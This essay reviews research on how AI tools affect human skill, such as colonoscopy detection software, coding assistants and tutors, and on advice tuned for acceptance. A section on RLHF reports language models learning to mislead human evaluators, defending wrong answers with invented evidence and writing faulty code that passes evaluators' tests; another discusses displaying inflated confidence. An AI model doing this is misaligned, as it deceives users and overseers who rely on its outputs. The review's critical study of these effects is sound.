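Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had detection software in half its examination rooms, so its doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, much as the Polish doctors did. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from rooms with the software to 2,356 similar patients from rooms without it. They tracked detection with a running total that drifts up or down if performance changes. In the rooms without software, doctors whose detection rate started at 25% or higher improved, and the others showed no significant change.

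The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some harm from the software. The researchers also excluded 13,245 of the 18,962 patients before matching. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study left out beginners and that some of the team had developed the software.

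Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different worry about the same data. The share of invasive cancers was 1.8% in the group without the software and 0.7% in the group with it, and high-grade adenomas showed a similar pattern. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts behind these percentages: 31 cancers against 16, and 79 high-grade adenomas against 72.

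With 2,356 patients in each group, 31 cancers would be 1.3%, so the published figures are probably percentages of growths rather than of patients. The software helps doctors find more small growths, which makes the serious ones a smaller share of the total. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were about equally common in the two groups. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and a doctor is unlikely to overlook something that large because of a marker elsewhere on the screen. More of the patients with cancer may simply have been examined in the rooms without software. Even if Henry and East are right, they describe distraction while the tool is on, not a loss of skill.

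In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a trial in Norway in which thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

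| | Before the software | Software on | Software off, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't exclude a moderate loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

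Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after it had been permanently removed. A drop in performance might therefore be real but temporary. It might also be confined to polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian trial did not count. Either would be better for patients than the lasting loss that "deskilling" suggests. On present evidence, the Polish study is a reason to monitor how carefully doctors work on days without the software, but only weak evidence that they are losing their skills.

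### Pilots and accountants

Aviation has a longer history of automation, and researchers there disagree about which skills suffer. Replying to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more difficulty with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended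 to do worse at these tasks.

The experiment did not test the same pilots before they had automation, so some of them may never have been good at these tasks. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that manual skills decline before cognitive skills.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a company that stopped using a program for its fixed-asset accounts, which cover things like buildings and machinery. The accountants' apparent loss of skill came to light by accident, once the program was gone. Their work is closer to that of an operator with an AI summary than colonoscopy is, but this is a single case, and no test from before the program shows how much the accountants once knew.

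### Learning with the answer available

Failure to learn a skill is easier to study than loss of one because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

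The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This matters because an engineer who can't find errors can't check what the assistant writes. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be chance.

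Anthropic's summary calls the participants "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Evidently, even experienced people can fail to learn a new part of their profession when a tool is doing the work. An experienced dispatcher could likewise fail to learn new equipment if the company installs it together with an AI assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. The table shows the patterns they identified.

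| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

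The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions might have learned well anyway. Each row also includes very few engineers, so the result doesn't establish that asking for explanations prevents the harm.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that randomly assigned different kinds of help to about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Fan reports that students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took unaided. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. The guided tutor therefore seems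 to have avoided the harm, but it did not clearly improve exam results either.

Some learners do gain from assistance. Fan also describes a supervised experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better than those who had trained without it, though it studied only six doctors. Detection software may help trainees learn by pointing out adenomas they have missed, whereas an assistant that supplies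 finished code gives learners much less reason to examine it.

Learners who use AI may also spend less time on the task, which could explain part of what they fail to learn. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 48% of those who used it. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on the last task. Shen and Tamkin's result is harder to explain this way because their two groups took about the same time.

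Most of these experiments lasted minutes or days. Data from learning websites cover years but are weaker evidence of cause. Fan describes one platform where, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could answer. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, so a school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were improving. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among those who used AI in place of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice.

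### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people that bear on the third sense of deskilling, withdrawn effort. In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-5, which had the solution ready. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could press a "skip" button to move on without answering, and pay was the same whatever they did.

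| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove those who couldn't do fractions. But someone with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group kept the kind of weak participants who were excluded from the other group.

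The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. The reading experiment is better evidence for the claim that AI makes people give up, because the difference in skipping was clear there.

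These adults can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the result doesn't show lost skill, but withdrawn effort may not explain all of it either. Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved, so extra skipping accounts for some of the gap. If the AI group in the second experiment had skipped no more often than the others, and had done as well on the additional problems as on those they attempted, the gap would have shrunk from 6 points to a little under 4. The remainder could reflect carelessness, or it could arise because the group without AI had just worked through 11 problems alone and was better warmed up. A bonus for right answers in the final test would have helped to separate these two explanations.

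The harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it that way, and they solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done similarly on the pretest. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, well above the group that had no access to it. Choosing not to use an assistant is unlikely to improve someone's arithmetic, so these were probably keener or more able people. Similar differences may separate those who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

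In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked for help. Slower solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the difference may not be an effect of the help.

Unlike these volunteers, a doctor can't skip a patient and has far more to lose than someone on a flat fee. Withdrawn effort in a hospital would probably look like a slightly quicker inspection or one fewer test, which nobody would record as giving up.

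Surveys are a poor substitute for measuring deskilling. In a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, 319 knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. They may well have been right, but tools are often meant to reduce effort, and the survey didn't test what they could do without AI. People also judge their own performance badly, as did the people who solved logic problems with AI. The same caution applies to a survey of American health workers that Lenharo (2026) cites in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, which doesn't show that they had lost any.

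### Does anyone need a skill that the tool always supplies?

People have given up many skills without regret. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

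This is a strong example because surgeons could eventually use the new technique to treat its own failures, so many patients no longer needed the old skill even as a backup. Until then, a patient with a complication still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. Chehade's story supports letting a skill go once something else has replaced it in emergencies as well as in routine work, but not as soon as the routine work is automated.

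Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a broader version of the objection. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading.

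That seems right, but only if people using the tool, after their skills have changed, perform at least as well as they did before they had it. The Polish figures don't show this, since detection was 25.3% with the software on, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. If the patients hadn't changed, the software would not have made up for the harm it caused. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software and did no worse after losing it, so there was little harm to weigh against the benefit.

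Some skills also matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues note that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, an engineer may never again need to write routine code by hand, but must understand code to find the assistant's errors. The objection is therefore strongest for skills that nobody needs to check the tool or learn anything else, and an employer would have to identify these one by one.

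### How much of this concerns judgement

Advisory tools mostly affect judgement, the ability to weigh incomplete or conflicting evidence and decide what to do. Most of the skills in these studies are of other kinds.

| Skill | Kind | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting adenomas or polyps | Detection | Budzyń, Okumura, Pedersen and their colleagues |
| Handling an aircraft's controls | Technique | Haslbeck and Hoermann; Casner and colleagues |
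| Working out an aircraft's position and next step | Reasoning, close to judgement | Casner and colleagues |
| Calculating with fractions | Technique | Liu and colleagues |
| Comparing the arguments of two short texts | Interpretation, close to judgement | Liu and colleagues |
| Understanding new code and finding its errors | Knowledge and diagnosis | Shen and Tamkin |

The effects may be larger for the skills closest to judgement. The pilots had more trouble with reasoning than with the controls, and the engineers' largest deficit was in finding errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gap was 13 points for reading and 6 for fractions once the researchers had fixed the flaw. This is only weak evidence, because the three studies used different people and methods, and the reading and fractions tests may not have been equally hard.

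None of the studies followed people who made real decisions from AI summaries for months and then tested them on the original records. Judgement may fade without use, as Bainbridge thought knowledge of a process does. But someone who rules on 50 recommendations a day may still be exercising judgement on each one. The evidence doesn't yet strongly favour either possibility.

### Practising without the tool

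The obvious countermeasure is to switch the tool off now and then. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, much as Bainbridge had suggested for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice" for doctors, in routine work or in simulation. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees in particular.

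The Polish centres were, in effect, already doing this. After the software was introduced, it was off for nearly half of the examinations. That is far more unaided practice than anyone would schedule, yet the detection rate in those examinations was lower than before the introduction. If a change in patients caused the drop, the result has no bearing on whether practice sessions work. But if the doctors had become less attentive, practice sessions alone would not have restored their attention. They might also have needed to be told that their unaided detection rate had fallen, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out.

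Practice should also exercise the part of the job that the tool does. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map display and the planned route practises handling the controls, which Casner and colleagues found fairly well preserved, but not the reasoning that gave the pilots more trouble. Similarly, an operator who normally works from summaries would need to work through some cases from the original record and reach a conclusion before seeing any AI output.

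The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations with the software and 31.9% before they had it, so a day of practice without it could leave some patients with polyps that the software would have caught. Doctors can avoid this by practising on simulations, or by giving an unaided opinion before running the software.

Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals record results with and without AI separately. This costs much less than regular practice, and a hospital could use the results to judge whether its doctors need such practice. In the Polish centres, the combined detection rate after the software arrived was 24%, which doesn't show how the rate differed between days with the software and days without it. A hospital still couldn't tell from separate figures whether the doctors or the patients had changed, so it would also need to record why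 each patient came and how long each inspection took.

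## Advice optimised to be followed

*Compliance-optimised advice* is advice selected or trained, on purpose or by accident, for how often people accept it. The acceptance rate is a tempting target because a hospital can calculate it from the tool's log alone, while measuring what doctors can do without the tool takes months of separate records.

A developer is optimising for compliance if they keep a change that makes people follow the tool more often but doesn't improve their decisions. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show this, because people also tend to accept advice because it is accurate or clear. Everything a tool displays could be true even if its developer had set it to withhold warnings that operators usually ignore.

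### Planning for a doctor who may not listen

Developers often compute the best sequence of decisions and recommend it as though people would carry out every step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask what a tool should recommend to someone who won't. In their model, the person has a habitual way of working and follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level. The result is a mixture:

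policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes a drug that is worth 50 to the patient. A stronger drug is worth 100 if the doctor also follows the next recommendation, to adjust the dose, and 0 if not. The doctor's habit is to prescribe the usual drug and never to adjust a dose. If the tool recommends the stronger drug, the doctor prescribes the usual one anyway with probability 1 − θ, and follows both recommendations with probability θ². In the remaining cases the patient gets the stronger drug at the wrong dose. The expected value is:

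100θ² + 50(1 − θ)

This exceeds 50 only if θ is above 0.5. When θ is 0.4, it is 46, so advice that would be ideal for a fully compliant doctor leaves this doctor's patients worse off than no advice would. An adherence-aware tool would therefore recommend the usual drug to any doctor whose θ is below 0.5.

The loss arises because the doctor decides again at each step whether to follow the plan. If the doctor instead made a single decision at the start, and followed the whole plan with probability θ, the stronger drug would be worth 100θ + 50(1 − θ), which is always more than 50.

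| Adherence θ | Stronger drug recommended, doctor decides at each step | Stronger drug recommended, doctor decides once | Usual drug recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

A doctor who reads "switch only if you will adjust the dose tomorrow" may well decide on both steps at once. In that case, explaining the condition plainly works better than quietly recommending the second-best drug. The model treats θ as fixed, so it leaves out any effect an explanation might have. But an explanation may not help if the dose adjustment falls to a colleague on the next shift who never saw the reasoning, and then it is sensible to plan for partial adherence.

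The adjusted advice is also uncomfortable because two patients with the same illness could get different recommendations if one of their doctors has a record of ignoring the tool. That doctor would see only "usual drug recommended" and might never learn that a better plan existed.

How much partial adherence matters depends on the work. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence rate θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice that ignores θ does worse than the person's habit by as large a margin as you like. In their simulation of machine maintenance, with a person whose habit was never to repair anything, such advice lost up to 13.34% of the return that adjusted advice would have earned. It lost nothing once θ reached 0.88. But when decisions are independent of one another, θ doesn't change which recommendation is best. A radiologist reading scans of unrelated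 patients should get the same recommendations whether they follow all of them or one in ten.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that if the tool adjusts its advice to θ, a higher θ never makes the result worse. They take this to suggest that trying to increase compliance is always worthwhile. The proof assumes that the tool has a correct description of the problem, which an operator who overrides it may doubt. In another of their examples, a person who follows the advice only some of the time can do better than one who always follows it or always follows habit.

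Their own aim is "not to increase adherence per se". *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) likewise separates research on getting people to adopt advice from research on adapting advice to people who follow only some of it. But in practice both need to measure how often a person follows advice. The paper's algorithm estimates this rate, θ, as the share of past recommendations the person has followed, and updates it after each decision. A company that has this figure for every operator could easily turn it into a target.

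### A tool that may stay silent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, extend the model by letting adherence vary with the situation and the recommendation, and by letting the tool withhold advice. Each piece of advice carries a penalty, β, because constant advice is annoying. The tool then advises only when advising now, and optimally from then on, would gain at least β over giving no further advice.

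For a single decision, the tool gives advice when the gain multiplied by θ, the chance that the operator accepts the advice, exceeds β. If β is 1, the tool gives advice that would gain 2 and has a 90% chance of acceptance, because the expected gain is 1.8. It would withhold advice that would gain 10 if the chance of acceptance were only 5%, since the expected gain would be 0.5.

Chen and colleagues say there is no need to advise an expert who already performs almost perfectly, which seems right. They say the same of someone who performs badly and is unlikely to listen, which is much harder to accept in a hospital or a control room, because that operator may be making the most serious mistakes. Without advice, the operator has no chance to reconsider and may assume that nothing is wrong, as the students in the cockpit experiment did when their aid gave no prompt. An investigator would also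 find no warning in the log later.

### Showing more confidence than the model has

A developer can also raise acceptance without changing the recommendation. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this by inflating the confidence displayed with it. People answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They marked their answer and their confidence on a single sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well before it was inflated.

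The researchers used several thousand such answers to model how people respond to advice. About half the time, people didn't move their marker at all. The researchers then calculated that displaying confidence well above the true figure would produce the best final answers. In a new experiment, they randomly assigned 50 Americans per topic to see either true or inflated confidence, and inflation improved accuracy on nearly all the topics. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

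These participants had good reason to listen to the advice, which was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. People in the earlier round had been right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing any advice. Pushing participants towards the advice was therefore likely to help, and it helped most where the advice was most accurate. The researchers had told the earlier participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, although for paintings it was right 90% of the time before they added random noise. If they told the later participants the same, the inflated confidence partly corrected for this understated accuracy. The study included no experts, who might have more to lose from being pushed towards the advice.

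Measuring success by accuracy also favours inflated confidence. To score well, a person only has to pick the likelier of two answers, but professionals often need the probability itself. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile only if the diagnosis is at least 80% likely. A tool that displays 90% when the true figure is 70% will lead a doctor to treat a patient who should have had another test, even if it names the likeliest diagnosis.

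Inflation also hides doubt, because the adjusted scale jumped sharply just above 50% and advice barely better than a coin toss appeared with considerable confidence. Readers in an earlier experiment were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the AI's uncertainty, and this adjustment would remove that help. The researchers' model of behaviour predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when advice was confident and wrong, partly because most had started with the right answer.

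Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they don't recommend the method for practical use. They also assumed that people wouldn't adapt. An operator who uses the tool for months may notice that advice marked 90% is right only 70% of the time, and will then discount advice marked 90% even when that figure is accurate.

### Convincing without exaggeration

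Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, want tools to offer advice that is "inherently convincing" to a particular expert, but without misstating its confidence. The expert decides first, and the tool then either disagrees or stays silent. The expected loss from disagreeing is:

p × (loss if the expert adopts the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss if the expert doesn't) + α

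Here p is the probability that the expert accepts the advice, estimated from that expert's past responses, and α is the penalty for time spent resolving the disagreement. If the total is higher than the expected loss when the expert decides without advice, the tool withholds the advice.

Suppose a mistake on a yes-or-no question costs 1 and the argument over the advice costs α = 0.1. If the advice is 80% likely to be right, an expert who switches to it cuts the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.2, a saving of 0.6. With a 10% chance of acceptance, the advice is worth only 0.06, which is less than α, so the tool withholds it. Advice that is 60% likely to be right but has a 90% chance of acceptance is worth 0.18, so the tool offers it even though it is less likely to be right.

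Yet the formula never rewards the tool for getting someone to accept advice that is probably wrong. If the advice is only 40% likely to be right, a higher chance of acceptance increases the expected loss, because the formula multiplies the advice's negative value by that chance. I'd call this method, like the models of adherence above, compliance-aware rather than compliance-optimised. Its weakness is that someone has to know how likely the advice is to be right. Wolczynski and colleagues tested it in simulations based on real data, not on experts at work, so how well it would work in practice is an open question.

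### Training on human approval

A language model's advice can end up optimised to be followed without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, such as training on text generated from written principles, but RLHF can still reward errors that raters miss and a confident tone that they like.

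The best-known experiment on this is now mostly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. For the questions, the approval used in training came from either ratings of similar answers or general preferences between chatbots. In every case, training raised the share of outputs that people judged correct but hardly changed the share that were actually correct.

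| Task and source of approval | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

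Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the set-up. The program cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted approval was not given the story. The trained model could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and predicted approval no longer rose while accuracy fell. They reran only this one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

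Wen and colleagues reply that real people don't have time to check long documents either. Their reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. Limited time is a fair reason to hide the story from the model that predicts approval, but not to hide most of it from the model that has to answer. Neither team tested the arrangement closest to an operator's, in which the tool has read the whole record and the person approving its answer hasn't.

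The programming result has held up better. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. After training, even faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short here too, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of this effect. Training a tool to pass the checks people make could therefore make its output harder to check without improving it.

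### What users rate highly

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on the approval of ordinary users has led commercial systems to mislead people. An operator pressing "accept" is more like an ordinary user than a paid rater. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined what users of its Claude models approve of. They searched for conversations that might leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Among 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, each of these risks was severe in fewer than one in a thousand.

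To measure approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average where people had acted on the AI's words or adopted its judgements in ways they often seemed to regret.

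Users' ratings can reflect a harm only if they have noticed it, so an operator who accepts a wrong recommendation and never learns the outcome would have no reason to mark it down. However, these users were consumers, and the risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% in software development. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

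Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a model trained to predict preferences would reproduce this taste. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad responses, generated up to 32 responses to each, and picked the one that the preference model scored highest. Picking from more responses did not much change how often the chosen one was bad. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, therefore neither strongly reproduced the taste seen in raw ratings nor corrected for it.

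### The harm done by ignored advice

The strongest argument for trying to raise compliance is that good advice doesn't help if people ignore it. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, which cut profitability by 5.77%. The stakes are higher in medicine. In the test where Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 83% and physicians 36%, physicians who accepted its answer with probability θ, regardless of whether it was right, would be correct in (36 + 47θ)% of cases. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise their accuracy from about 60% to 78%. Few improvements to the system itself could do as much, and a developer who knew this and made no effort to be persuasive would owe patients an explanation.

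I think this is a good reason to care about acceptance, but not to optimise for it. The acceptance rate counts any recommendation that someone follows as a success, even a wrong one. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and operators who override a wrong answer find the right one. The developer has a current version and two possible replacements, one more persuasive and one easier to check.

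| Version | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 810 | 50 | 86.0% | 860 |
| More persuasive | 855 | 90 | 94.5% | 865 |
| Easier to check | 855 | 30 | 88.5% | 925 |

A developer who chooses by acceptance rate will pick the persuasive version, which leads to five more correct decisions than the current one but nearly doubles the number of errors that get through. The version that is easier to check leads to 60 more correct decisions than the persuasive one. All 60 come from operators overriding wrong advice, which lowers that version's acceptance rate.

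A useless tool could even get 100% of its recommendations followed by predicting what the operator was about to do and recommending that. A milder form of this may be common, since every log includes cases where the operator would have made the same choice anyway. When the physicians treating sepsis decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, their decisions matched it 8% of the time.

The merchants' overrides lowered profits on products in decline but raised them on products that were still growing, where the tool had little sales history to work from. A manager who pushed the merchants to accept every recommendation would have lost those gains, and would have done better to find out where the overrides were going wrong.

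Developers can also use overrides to find what a tool has missed. At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, workers sometimes packed orders in smaller boxes than the software recommended, because it did not account for items that fold or compress. They also sometimes chose larger boxes, perhaps to save effort. Sun and colleagues, whose work Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe, changed the recommendation for orders that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Overrides fell by 19.3%, but that might only mean that the new recommendations matched what workers would have done anyway. Packing time also fell, by 4.5%, which is better evidence that the advice had improved.

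## Evidence-first output: showing the material before, or instead of, a recommendation

A tool whose advice is easy to check can work better than a persuasive one. Evidence-first output is one proposed way to build such a tool. It presents the relevant material, for and against, before or instead of a recommendation, so the operator has something to judge besides the tool's answer. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people decide better this way.

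### Two kinds of adviser

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, tells you what counts for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than a hundred people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster.

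Most advisory tools pick an answer and then justify it, an approach that Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, calls "recommend and defend". Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI* and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three plausible diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor chooses one to examine. If the doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then ask about another diagnosis, such as melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

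Miller argues that this suits how experts think, because they form a hunch early and then test it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. This supports showing people evidence against their own idea, but it also suggests that a balanced list won't help much unless the reader uses it to test an idea.

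Miller recommends the approach for fairly serious decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time to explore the options. That would exclude a reviewer who has to clear hundreds of outage requests a day. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than reading a recommendation.

### One recommendation, rewritten

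The plant with two cooling pumps shows the difference. A tool that recommends might write this for the day supervisor:

> Release pump A at 08:00 as planned. Pump B's bearing overheated last night, but it returned to normal after greasing and has stayed cool since.

An evidence-first version would ask whether pump B is fit to take over and set out what the log contains on that question:

| Log entry | Bearing on whether B is fit |
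|---|---|
| 22:50: bearing still at 79 °C, 25 minutes after greasing | Against |
| 22:50 to 03:00: bearing cooled to 31 °C with B switched off | Neither, since any stopped pump cools |
| 03:00: fitter thinks the grease fixed it | Weakly for |
| No entry | B has not run since 22:50, so nobody has tested the repair |

Other additions to the recommendation would have helped the supervisor less. An explanation would have given more reasons for releasing pump A. A link to the log would have left the supervisor to work out what to look for. A confidence score of 85% would have indicated some doubt, but not that it concerned a pump nobody had restarted.

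The right-hand column has a mathematical counterpart, the *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)]

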